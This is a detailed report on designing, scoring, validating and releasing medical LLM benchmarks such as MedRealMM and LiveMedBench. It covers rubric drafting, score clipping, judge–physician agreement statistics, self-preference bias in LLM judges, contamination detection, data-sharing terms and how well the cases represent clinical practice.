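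The rule for combining the panel's votes can matter as much as who is on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. In one, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Builders should therefore publish the individual votes along with the final verdict.

### How MedRealMM's rubrics were written

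A rubric can accept several good answers, so it suits open-ended advice. Rubrics take a long time to write, so Zhou and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to produce the first drafts for MedRealMM. The model generated a list of criteria from each case and the platform doctor's original reply, with weights between −20 and 20. Positive weights reward content such as a correct diagnosis or a useful safety warning, while negative weights penalise unsafe, contradictory or invented statements.

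Physicians then reviewed the draft and commented on missing criteria, wrong weights and clinical mistakes. Claude revised the rubric using their comments, and the physicians reviewed it again, for three rounds in total. Part of the physicians' job was to remove or loosen criteria that followed the original reply too closely, so that a different but equally good answer could still earn full marks.

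The athlete's foot criterion described earlier shows why these corrections matter. Claude's draft required advice to continue treatment for two to four weeks after the symptoms disappeared. The physician cut this to one or two weeks. A reply recommending three weeks of cream and one further week would fail the draft criterion but meet the corrected one.

Zhou and colleagues moved foot care out of an 8-point criterion that also covered duration. Under the draft, a reply with only the right duration should have earned nothing, because their judge's instructions require every part of a combined criterion. They say, however, that the change stopped such a reply from earning all 8 points. It now earns 5 of the 8, which seems fairer. Dasula and colleagues had a similar problem with questions that asked about several things at once, and split their original 34 questions into 46.

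LiveMedBench depends much more on software. Qwen3-4B writes each rubric after discarding any of the forum doctor's advice that is unrelated to the case's main theme. If the theme is emergency referral, for example, it drops long-term dietary advice. This keeps the rubric focused, but models get no credit for other useful advice. Yan and colleagues report that two physicians checked a sample of 50 cases, and one approved 96% of the criteria and the other 91%.

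Even a carefully written rubric can penalise only the errors its writers anticipated. MedRealMM tells its judge to decide whether the answer meets the criterion, using no more than "medical common sense" to check facts. If a model recommends a dangerous herbal remedy that the rubric doesn't mention, its score may not change.

### Calculating the score

MedRealMM and LiveMedBench use the same formula for each case:

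score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights, limited to between 0 and 1

The model's overall score is the average across cases.

In an invented case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what he can take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen would increase his risk of bleeding, and stopping warfarin could lead to a stroke. The rubric has five criteria:

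| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and similar painkillers | +8 |
| Suggests paracetamol | +6 |
| Asks about swelling, fever or injury | +6 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −12 |
| Tells him to stop warfarin without consulting his doctor | −16 |

The positive weights add up to 20. Five possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Calculation | Before the limit | Reported score |
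|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the good advice and nothing harmful | 20 ÷ 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Only tells him to rest the knee | 0 ÷ 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about swelling, then recommends ibuprofen | (6 − 12) ÷ 20 | −30% | 0% |
| Recommends ibuprofen and stopping warfarin | (−12 − 16) ÷ 20 | −140% | 0% |
| Gives all the good advice but also tells him to stop warfarin | (20 − 16) ÷ 20 | 20% | 20% |

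The advice to rest the knee is unhelpful but harmless. It scores zero, the same as the advice to take ibuprofen and stop warfarin, which could kill him. The last answer is also dangerous, but it scores higher than the advice to rest.

The problem also affects the overall score, which is an average across cases. Suppose two models each score 80% on nine cases. On the tenth, the first model's advice to the man is to rest his knee, and the second's is to take ibuprofen and stop warfarin. Both score 0% on that case, so both average 72%. Without the lower limit, the second model would average 58%.

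One reasonable argument for a limit is that, without it, a single bad answer could cancel out several good ones, and the size of the penalty would depend on how many negative criteria the rubric's writers happened to include. A builder can keep the limit and separately report how often each model meets a serious negative criterion. Zhou and colleagues partly do this by reporting the average number of positive and negative criteria each model meets. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive criteria than the platform's doctors did, but also more negative ones.

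Other benchmarks don't let good advice make up for bad in the same way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, requires an answer to reach a minimum level of coverage, and PhysicianBench requires a model to pass every checkpoint in a task. These strict rules make a high score more reassuring, but a model can fail for a minor omission as well as for a dangerous mistake.

Longer answers can also score better simply because they have more chances to meet the positive criteria. MedRealMM's rubrics include length limits to reflect those of the platform. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

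### Measuring agreement between judges and physicians

Scores calculated this way also depend on whether the LLM judge applies the criteria as physicians would. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 cases with 1,797 criteria. A physician panel and three LLM judges graded the same answers from Claude Opus 4.7.

They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a less familiar alternative to Cohen's kappa. Both adjust the share of verdicts on which two graders agree for the agreement expected by chance. The two statistics estimate chance agreement differently, and the difference is large when most criteria have the same verdict.

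Suppose a physician and a judge each decide that an answer meets 80 of 100 criteria:

| | Judge says met | Judge says not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician says met | 75 | 5 |
| Physician says not met | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. For kappa, chance agreement is how often they would agree if each said "met" at random 80% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

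For AC1, chance agreement is twice the share of "met" verdicts multiplied by the share of "not met" verdicts:

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.85

The same verdicts therefore look moderately reliable by kappa and very reliable by AC1. If half the criteria had been met, both statistics would have been 0.80. So an AC1 from one study can't be compared directly with a kappa from another.

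Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with AC1 because kappa is unstable on lopsided data. AC1 was 0.81 to 0.83 between the physicians and each judge, and 0.87 to 0.89 between pairs of judges. With GPT-5 as the judge, agreement with the physicians was 0.77 on positive criteria and 0.92 on negative ones.

The judge could reach the AC1 of 0.92 while missing many harmful statements, because most answers probably avoid most of the listed dangers. Suppose physicians find that 80 of 1,000 negative criteria apply, and the judge also finds 80, but only 45 are the same. They agree on 930 of the 1,000, which gives an AC1 of 0.92, but the judge has missed 35 of the 80 harmful statements. Kappa for the same verdicts would be 0.52. A builder should publish the full table of verdicts, or at least the share of harmful statements that the judge catches.

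LiveMedBench compared GPT-4.1, working through the rubric, with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. The rubric scores correlated more strongly with the physicians' scores than the overall marks did (0.54 against 0.26). This favours rubrics, but with 50 cases the plausible ranges overlap (roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50). The physicians also agreed with each other better than the judge agreed with them (F1 of 0.89 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect).

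In the review by Li and colleagues, 13 studies reported raw agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96%. Agreement tended to be higher for narrow tasks with explicit criteria and lower for subjective ones such as counselling.

### The Mayo Clinic's judge

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) measured how well an LLM judge performs on a narrow task at the Mayo Clinic. Their study, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, used 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a chatbot that answered questions about preparation and recovery. Two physicians independently reviewed every exchange and resolved their disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary.

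The physicians sorted the exchanges into four groups, according to whether the question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot had responded properly. The judge followed the same sequence of decisions and could consult the clinic's approved guidance. It chose the same group as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

The table combines the groups to show only whether the chatbot's response was right.

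| | Judge says right | Judge says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians say right | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians say wrong | 35 | 322 | 357 |

The judge caught 90% of the faulty responses and missed the other 35. For this table, kappa is 0.84, and AC1 would be about 0.89. The judge and the physicians also gave the chatbot similar overall accuracy, at about 71% and 72% respectively.

In half of the 50 cases where the judge rejected a response that the physicians had accepted, the reason was that the response was too general. In another 10, the judge rejected the response for a generic or overly cautious instruction to seek emergency care. Some of these rejections may have been fair, so the judge was not necessarily wrong in every case.

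The result supports using this judge to screen this chatbot's responses. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because the task was unusually well defined. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every exchange were independent, when patients contributed more than 11 exchanges each on average.

The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model is wrong about fasting before surgery, for example, it could give the wrong advice as the chatbot and approve it as the judge. The judge was slightly stricter than the physicians overall, so it wasn't approving everything the chatbot wrote. But repeating the test with another company's model as the judge would show whether the 35 missed errors came from shared mistakes.

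### Judges that favour their own answers

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether 12 models favoured their own answers when judging themselves and each other. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 54% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met in its own answers than in those of an unrelated model. This raised its score by about 4 points compared with the score a group of judges gave it. Across all the models, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and negative criteria were particularly vulnerable to it.

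The bias wasn't universal, since Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. The standard for these HealthBench comparisons was a majority vote of five language models, so the results show where a judge differs from other judges, not necessarily where it is wrong. In tests with objectively checkable criteria, using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

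McKinney and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family from the models being tested. MedRealMM doesn't fully follow this, since its judge is Gemini 3 Pro and two of the tested models are also Gemini models. Its comparison of three judges doesn't show whether this affected the scores, because all three graded only Claude's answers. Any bias towards Gemini would have made Claude's lead look smaller than it is, and could have changed how the Gemini models ranked against the others.

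### Comparing models with doctors on MedRealMM

Zhou and colleagues also had the judge score doctors' replies, which gives the models' scores some context. The table shows results from mid-2026 on one sample of 200 cases.

| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ample time and reference materials | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7% |
| Doctors during routine work on the platform | 50.3% |
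| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

Claude and the routine replies are about tied. If scores on individual cases typically vary by about 25 points around the average, the margin of error for 200 cases is about 3.5 points either way. The unhurried doctors' lead of more than 9 points is too large to dismiss as chance. On the full set of 5,620 cases, the routine replies scored higher than every model.

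Even the unhurried doctors missed about 40% of the available points. Their replies were probably better than that suggests, because a rubric lists everything that would improve a reply, and a sensible doctor with a length limit leaves some of it out. A score of 60% is therefore a better guide than 100% to what a careful doctor would write, though a model could score higher by being more thorough without being less safe.

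On the separate set of 200 cases used to check the judges, the physician panel scored Claude's answers at 59.5%. Gemini, the benchmark's usual judge, scored the same answers at 52.0%, Kimi K2.5 at 52.7% and GPT-5 at 49.3%. Most of the difference came from positive criteria, which the physicians were more willing to accept as met than the judge, which is instructed to be strict.

The panel's 59.5% for Claude can't be compared directly with the unhurried doctors' 60.1%, because the cases and the graders were different. Physicians might well have given the doctors' replies higher marks too. If they had added 7 points to both, the gap between Claude and the unhurried doctors would be unchanged. To find out whether the two are equally good, a panel would need to grade both sets of replies on the same cases without knowing who wrote them.

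Results by specialty are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 51% and 58% in nearly all the main specialty groups, but in psychiatry neither the doctors nor any model scored above 40%. In traditional Chinese medicine, the platform's doctors beat the best model by 14 points. The models may know less about the subject. The rubrics may also favour the remedy in the original reply when other practitioners would choose a different one for the same complaint.

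### Whether the rubrics favour their authors

MedRealMM's method could favour the platform doctors and Claude. The rubrics started from the doctors' replies, which may raise the doctors' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and revised the criteria, so they may resemble what Claude, the highest-scoring model, would put in an answer.

Zhou and colleagues required physicians to approve each rubric and let them remove criteria that copied the original reply. They used a judge from a different company than Claude and did not give it the original reply when grading. They also used separate cases for the doctors' unhurried replies and for checking the judges, so that nobody would write replies after seeing the rubrics.

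These precautions help, but they don't rule out either bias. The routine replies scored only 50%, which shows that the rubrics required much more than the original doctor wrote. The extra criteria must have come from Claude or from the reviewing physicians, and the team doesn't report how many came from each. People who edit a draft also tend to keep most of it, even if they would have written something different themselves.

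Claude tends to meet more positive criteria than the platform's doctors. This may be because it gives more thorough advice, or because it drafted the criteria and included things it usually mentions. A fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish between these explanations. For 100 cases, physicians could write rubrics from scratch without seeing the original reply or Claude's draft, and another company's model could draft a third set. If Claude's lead over the other models held up on all three sets of rubrics, there would be little reason to worry. If it shrank on the new rubrics, the published lead would partly reflect who wrote the criteria.

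### Setting a standard for the urgent care chatbot

For the urgent care chatbot, the most important judgement is which of its three levels of care to recommend. Two doctors could make this decision independently for each case, without seeing the original reply, and a third could settle disagreements. If the two doctors choose neighbouring levels, the team should mark the case and accept either answer. A split between staying at home and going to an emergency department needs a proper discussion, and probably means the case lacks essential information.

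A short rubric can cover the rest of the advice. The team should report missed emergencies and other dangerous advice separately, so that good advice about rest and fluids can't offset them.

The team also needs to test its judge on dangerous answers. If 3% of the chatbot's replies are dangerous, a random sample of 200 will contain only about six, which is too few to show how often the judge misses them. Doctors could write another 100 replies with realistic mistakes, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait until morning. If the judge misses even a few of these, doctors should read every reply to an emergency case.

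## Releasing the benchmark and keeping it unseen and current

After finishing the cases, rubrics and judge, a builder must decide who may see them. Wide access lets other people find mistakes, but it also makes contamination more likely, meaning that the cases, or text close to them, end up in a model's training data. A model trained on a case may have memorized the answer, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new patient.

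### Four ways to release the cases

| Release | Privacy | Reproducibility | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Depends entirely on the masking, since nobody can recall the files | Anyone can rerun the test and check every case | Likely sooner or later |
| Signed agreement | Masking, plus a promise from each user | Approved users can rerun and check everything | Less likely, if users are careful |
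| Server that runs submitted models | Cases stay with the builder | Outsiders get scores but can't check the cases | Unlikely, if the model really runs on the server |
| No release | Cases stay with the builder | Readers have to trust the published results | Least likely, but the builder's own tests can expose the cases |

*MedLoCoMo*, the set of invented conversations based on MIMIC-IV records, is publicly available on GitHub. According to its ethics statement, the release contains no original MIMIC notes, but users should treat it as sensitive medical data. However, the appendix lists the "formed packet" for each hospital stay among the released files, and a packet contains the discharge notes and scan reports from which the model wrote the conversation. Unless the team removed this text before release, the download includes original notes. Builders should check audit files such as these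 packets as carefully as they check the cases.

MIMIC-Ext-SynNotes is a collection of MIMIC notes that language models rephrased. Since October 2026, PhysioNet has offered it only to credentialed users, in line with its guidelines on derived data.

A benchmark can be described publicly even if its full data is shared only under a signed agreement. Yang and Yu's *Request access to the MedDocBench full dataset* describes a test of how well models read clinical forms. Anyone can see the description and terms, but Yang and Yu manually approve each request for the full files after asking about the requester's institution and project.

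A server like the one for MedHELM's private sets keeps the cases away from users, but it works best for models with open weights, because testing a closed model means sending the cases to its developer. Someone who submits many versions of a model can use the scores to tune it to the cases, so the builder should limit submissions.

Outsiders could also examine the cases in a trusted research environment, a secure system where approved people can work with data without downloading it. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, supports using such systems and logging what people do in them, but argues that institutions must also be accountable for what happens to the data after they grant access.

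A benchmark may be seen before it is released. Zhou and colleagues tested closed models through APIs, so the systems of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Moonshot processed MedRealMM cases before outside researchers could download them. Anthropic's systems also received the doctors' replies, because the team used Claude to draft the rubrics from them. Builders should at least record which company received which version of the benchmark.

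### What MedRealMM's users agree to

MedRealMM's data use agreement allows research evaluation, including private testing by companies. The table lists the agreement's main conditions, with a guess at how anyone would discover a breach.

| Condition | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|
| Don't try to identify patients or doctors, or link cases to other data for that purpose | The person publishes or uses what they found |
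| Don't pass the raw data to anyone who hasn't signed | A copy appears online |
| Don't train a generative model to impersonate JD Health's clinical service | The model reaches the public |
| Disclose any MedRealMM content in a model's training data | A contamination test, or an insider |
| Cite MedRealMM when publishing results on it | An ordinary literature search |

The training condition bans only models that impersonate the platform, so a company could perhaps train an ordinary medical chatbot on all 5,620 cases and comply by disclosing it. But the agreement could also be read as permitting only evaluation, which would rule out training altogether. A benchmark's agreement should say in one sentence whether users may train models on the data. *OpenMHC* (2026), a release of data for models that work with wearable devices, has a clearer rule. It lets users train generative models only if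 nobody can obtain or recreate the data from those models.

"Raw data" is also ambiguous. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues use "raw" for the consultations before masking, which they don't release. The ban presumably covers the masked files too, but a user could argue that it doesn't.

According to the abstract, the benchmark will be released publicly on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The appendix describes a portal where users must first accept the agreement. Both can be true, since Hugging Face can restrict access to a dataset's files while leaving its description public.

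Patients can ask JD Health to remove their cases from future versions, but this only helps those who know their consultation is in the benchmark. The public log of removals doesn't name the person who asked, but if it gives the case number, anyone with an old copy can see which case a patient asked to have removed. The team could instead publish only the number of removals and require users to delete the old version when a new one comes out. The main conditions that Zhou and colleagues list don't require users to delete old versions.

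Removing cases needn't harm the benchmark. Taking out 10 of the 5,620 cases can change a model's average by at most about 0.2 points, although it could change the average for a department with few cases by more.

### How far the terms can be enforced

A contract works best against an institution that wants to keep its access and its reputation. It is much weaker against someone who secretly tries to identify a patient, and it doesn't bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy or a company that scrapes one from the web.

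UK Biobank, which holds genetic, lifestyle and health information on 500,000 volunteers, approves its users, but in April 2026 participants' data appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed a clear breach of contract by three academic institutions with approved access. The Guardian had revealed about a month earlier that UK Biobank's data had repeatedly appeared online, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*.

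UK Biobank suspended all access to its research platform and began limiting the size of files that researchers could export. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with closer checks on researchers and institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties. These measures may deter others, but they can't retrieve a file that somebody has already copied. They also delayed the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong.

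Copies also spread without theft. Women in AI describes a study that found 640 duplicates of a skin-lesion dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The original files take up 38 gigabytes and the copies 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Several popular copies lacked the original source or licence information, so their users might never learn that a patient had withdrawn.

A builder can make leaks easier to trace by giving each user a slightly different copy, perhaps with a few harmless punctuation changes. If a copy appears online, the builder can use those changes to trace it to the person who received it. This works only if the builder records which changes are in each copy and the leaker doesn't tidy the text.

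### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has trained on the benchmark is to search its training data for the cases, but usually only the developer can do this. The benchmark's builder can help by putting a canary, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and discard any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file containing it. Neither method detects copies of the cases that lack the string.

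An outsider can also give a model the first half of a case and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If the model's probabilities are available, the outsider can check whether it assigns a much higher probability to the original wording than to a good paraphrase. These methods detect memorised wording, so they may miss a model that has learned a forum doctor's advice but can't recite the thread. They would be especially unreliable for LiveMedBench, whose software rewrites every thread.

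The simplest precaution is to set test patients aside from the start. Stanford also uses its collection of records to develop AI models, so Cahoon and colleagues took BRIE's patients only from the part reserved for testing.

A builder who can't rule out contamination may be able to detect it by comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model can't have trained on conversations that took place after that date.

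### LiveMedBench's older and newer cases

Yan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 38 models in early 2026. They used a model's release date if its developer hadn't disclosed the cutoff. Thirty-two of the models (84%) scored lower on cases from after the cutoff. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2.

They compared the newer cases with the full set, which includes those same newer cases, so the figures understate the difference between old and new. If *p* is the share of cases from after the cutoff:

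full score − new score = (1 − *p*) × (old score − new score)

For example, if a quarter of the cases are new and the model scores 3 points lower on them than on the full set, it scores 4 points lower on them than on the old cases.

The 84% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models answered many of the same new cases. If those cases happened to be harder, nearly every model would do worse, whatever it had trained on. The 38 results therefore can't be treated as independent coin tosses, which would almost never produce 32 heads.

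Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but a different mix of cases could also explain it. The newer cases might come from harder specialties or include more Chinese cases. The forums may also have changed, since people can now take easy questions to a chatbot and leave the difficult ones for doctors.

Outdated knowledge probably can't explain much of a large drop. Most advice on athlete's foot or migraine is the same as it was two years ago. Suppose a model normally scores 30%, and 5% of the new cases depend on something it couldn't have learned. Scoring zero on all of those would lower its average by only 1.5 points. For a 4-point drop, more than 13% of the new cases would have to depend on something it couldn't have learned.

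### What the retrieval experiment can explain

To test the role of knowledge, Yan and colleagues gave six models the January 2026 cases both with and without passages retrieved from outside medical sources.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23% | 36.84% | 37.17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28% | 24.21% | 27.39% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.61% | 24.54% | 25.21% |
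| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03% | 23.24% | 24.18% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46% | 16.19% | 20.45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45% | 8.68% | 15.47% |

Retrieval helped every model. Qwen3-14B recovered all of its lost performance, while GPT-5.2 recovered only 14% of its loss. Yan and colleagues conclude that the failures on new cases stem from gaps in knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

However, retrieval was not used on the older cases. It might help just as much there, and the gap between old and new would then remain. All three explanations also predict some gain from retrieval on the newer cases. A model that had memorised old cases would benefit from looking things up when it met unfamiliar ones, and so would a model facing harder topics.

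Their error analysis also suggests that missing knowledge isn't the explanation, since knowledge gaps accounted for at most 8% of failures. This evidence isn't decisive, because the analysis didn't restrict cases by date.

January 2026 may also have too few cases for a reliable comparison. If the 2,756 cases were spread evenly from January 2023 through January 2026, about 75 would fall in the final month. With scores that typically vary by 25 points from case to case, the margin of error on a model's average for that month would be nearly 6 points either way, so GPT-5.2's drop of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

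Comparing models with different cutoffs would be more informative. In this invented example, the first model's training ended in mid-2024 and the second's in early 2026:

| Model | 2023 cases | Late 2025 cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cutoff | 30% | 24% | 6 points |
| Later cutoff | 33% | 30% | 3 points |

The second model could have seen both sets, so its 3-point drop suggests that the later cases are harder. Contamination or outdated knowledge could explain the other 3 points or so of the first model's drop. Doctors could then set aside the cases whose answers depend on recent changes in medicine. If the extra drop remained, contamination would be the likelier cause. One pair of models is weak evidence, because a stronger model may handle hard cases better. But Yan and colleagues list dates from October 2023 to January 2026 for their 38 models, so they could make many such comparisons.

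So LiveMedBench gives reasonable grounds to suspect contamination but doesn't confirm it. The effect also seems small compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.2 led Grok 4.1 by 11 points on the full set, nearly three times Kimi K2's drop.

### Adding new cases and retiring old ones

LiveMedBench adds cases every week, but a model trained in autumn 2026 may well have seen the threads from January. The additions therefore keep training data out of the test only if the model is scored on cases posted after its training cutoff. To compare two models fairly, the builder should use cases posted after both cutoffs, since scoring each model from its own cutoff would test them on different cases.

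The reference answers to old cases can also become outdated. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered its recommended age for starting routine mammograms from 50 to 40. Suppose a 43-year-old American asked on a forum in 2023 whether she needed one, and a doctor replied that it was a personal choice until 50. A rubric based on that reply would now penalise a model for giving the current recommendation.

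Builders can find outdated cases more easily if they record the date and guideline behind each criterion, because they can then search for the affected cases when a guideline changes. Software like LiveMedBench's Validator could also recheck old cases every few months. A clinician should review the cases it flags, and can often correct the rubric and keep the case. Adding "answer as of March 2023" to the question would also keep the rubric valid, but it would test the model's knowledge of past guidelines, which is of little use to a patient today.

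### Keeping scores comparable

A change in a benchmark's cases can look like a change in the models. Suppose an older model scored 60% on the first version, and scores 55% when the builder reruns it on the second. A new model that scores 58% on the second version is 3 points better than the older one, but it would look 2 points worse if compared with the original 60%.

An older model can be rerun only while it is still available, and companies withdraw closed models. Open-weight models make better anchors because the builder can store them and run them on every version of the benchmark. Several anchors are better than one, since a change in the cases may affect some models more than others.

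So far, only one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, has been tested on both BRIE's original questions and the regenerated ones. Cahoon and colleagues count the two sets as similar because the model's recall differed by 3 points, within a 5-point margin. That margin is reasonable for showing that the generator still works, but too loose for ranking models across versions. On the original questions, with as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. A 5-point change in difficulty would equal the gap between first and second place.

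The judge can change too. LiveMedBench's judge is a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which OpenAI will eventually retire. If the builder has kept every model's answers, a new judge can regrade them, and comparing the old and new scores will show how much stricter or more lenient the new judge is. A builder who also keeps the score for each case can recalculate old averages whenever a patient withdraws or a guideline changes, without running any model again.

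## How well the cases represent clinical practice

Keeping a benchmark private, up to date and comparable across versions does not ensure that it has the right mix of cases, which depends on what the cases are supposed to represent. A thousand randomly chosen chats from JD Health would represent the company's traffic very well, health care across China much less well, and a village clinic in Kenya hardly at all.

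Representativeness has at least six dimensions, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on another.

| What the cases might represent | A mismatch in a benchmark or source with real material |
|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone in ThReadMed-QA uses Reddit |
| Complaints | Every MedRealMM case includes a photo |
| Clinicians | The notes behind BRIE come from one university hospital's staff |
| Settings | MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive care, but not family doctors |
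| Languages | MedRealMM is entirely in Chinese |
| Time | ThReadMed-QA's posts end in June 2023 |

A real case shows that a situation occurred at least once, but to learn how often it occurs, the builder needs a count from outside the benchmark. A set of 500 real chats would represent clinical practice poorly if they were all about acne. An invented set could have the right mix of ages and complaints even if none of its patients wrote like real people.

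### Who uses telehealth

The most detailed public figures on who uses telehealth come from the US, where telehealth mostly means phone or video appointments rather than the text chats that JD Health stores. These figures are therefore only a rough guide to who would appear in a chat log.

Older people were more likely than young children to use telemedicine in 2021. CDC's *Percentage of Persons Who Used Telemedicine During the Past 12 Months* (2023) reported use by 17.2% of children under 10, 45.5% of people in their seventies, and 39.3% of those aged 80 or over. Older people also see doctors more often, which probably explains much of the difference. CDC's *Telemedicine Use Among Adults* reported that 42.0% of women and 31.7% of men used it that year, and that use rose with education.

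The pattern for income is less clear. Medicare is the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that 35% of Medicare patients who also had Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, used telehealth in 2024, compared with 23% of those without Medicaid. But Medical Xpress (2024) reported from a national survey that uninsured adults under 65 used telehealth less than insured ones in 2021 and 2022. A log may therefore contain many poorer patients with insurance and very few without it, a difference that a builder would miss by recording only "low income".

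Rural patients use telehealth less than urban patients in every source here. Medicare telehealth use in 2024 was 26% in urban areas and 19% in rural areas. FAIR Health (2026) found a wider gap in insurance claims from early 2026, when 18.6% of urban patients and 10.3% of rural patients had a telehealth claim.

Studies disagree on whether patients with limited English use telehealth less. In a review summarised by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, five of seven US studies of overall use found significantly lower use among these patients. Epic Research's *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*, which draws on records from a software vendor's customers, instead reports higher use among non-English speakers. Epic's measure may explain part of the difference, because it counts the share of primary care visits that took place by telehealth and so leaves out anyone who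 had no visit. Benchmark builders can't assume either pattern holds for their own source.

The doctors in a telehealth log aren't typical either. In *Telemedicine Use Among Office-based Physicians in 2021 and 2024*, Myrick, Mahar and Ward (2026) found that 86.2% of US primary care doctors used telemedicine in 2024, compared with 60.1% of surgeons.

The largest skew is in patients' reasons for seeking care. HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports that more than 45% of US mental health visits took place by telehealth, compared with 3.3% of other visits. If one visit in ten were for mental health, every 1,000 visits would include about 45 mental health visits by telehealth and 30 other telehealth visits, so mental health would account for about 60% of telehealth visits. In China, JD Health's traffic is mostly dermatology,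 internal medicine and pediatrics. Benchmarks built from random samples of US and Chinese telehealth visits could therefore test very different skills.

The mix of patients also changes over time. In CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), the share of eligible patients who used telehealth fell from 48% in 2020 to 23% in 2025. Many people in a 2020 log would normally have seen a doctor in person but used telehealth because clinics had closed. A log from 2025 contains a larger share of people who chose telehealth or had no easy alternative.

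This report has no equally detailed breakdown for China, but *Trends in Internet Infrastructure Development and Online Health Use in China* (Wu and Qiu, 2026) gives national survey totals. China had 393 million users of online health services in June 2025, or 35% of its internet users. That count includes people who only ordered medicine or read health advice. Internet access reached 84.9% of urban residents and 69.2% of rural residents, so nearly a third of rural residents could appear in a chat log only if someone else wrote for them.

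### Forum users and single hospitals

Nobody keeps official statistics on who posts to r/AskDocs. Reddit users overall are younger than the general population and more often male, and the forum is in English. People also turn to strangers for reasons such as cost, embarrassment, a long wait for an appointment, or a doctor who didn't convince them. The forum asks posters to state their age and sex, so a benchmark builder could extract both and publish the distribution with little effort.

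Hospital databases have much better information about their patients, but each covers a single institution. MIMIC-IV comes from a teaching hospital in Boston. Massachusetts has one of the lowest uninsured rates in the US, so the database probably includes few people who couldn't pay for care and put it off until they collapsed. It also contains very few cases of malaria or snakebite. Its tables record insurance, language and race, so benchmark builders can compare any sample of cases with the whole database, but not with patients at other hospitals.

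STARR's records come from Stanford, a university hospital that takes complicated referrals in one of the richest parts of the country. The e-consults used in PhysicianBench narrow the sample further toward hard cases, because a primary care doctor writes one only when they have a question they can't settle alone. A model that does badly on these tasks might still handle routine ones.

The number of patients matters as well as the number of questions. BRIE has 508 questions but only 68 patients, or about 7.5 questions each. Answers about the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, because one chart may be tidy and another chaotic. If scores on two questions about the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, an invented but modest figure, the usual adjustment is:

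508 ÷ [1 + (7.5 − 1) × 0.1] = 308

The 508 questions would then estimate a model's performance on new patients about as precisely as 308 independent questions would. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent number would be about 172.

### What text leaves out

Some parts of practice are missing from every text source, however carefully the builder samples it. A doctor examining a painful abdomen feels whether the muscles tighten under the hand. The chart may record only "abdomen soft", and a chat contains nothing about this unless the patient thinks to press on the abdomen and describe the result. A benchmark made from text can test how a model uses a written finding, but not whether anyone could have obtained that finding.

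Transcripts also lose the patient's tone. "I'm fine, really" means something different from a cheerful patient than from one who is short of breath or near tears. Audio recordings keep the tone, but most benchmark builders work from transcripts.

Other patients leave no usable case because they abandon the chat. Platforms often store the beginnings of these conversations, but benchmark builders tend to filter them out, as MedRealMM did. A patient who leaves after waiting 20 minutes may have felt better or gone to hospital.

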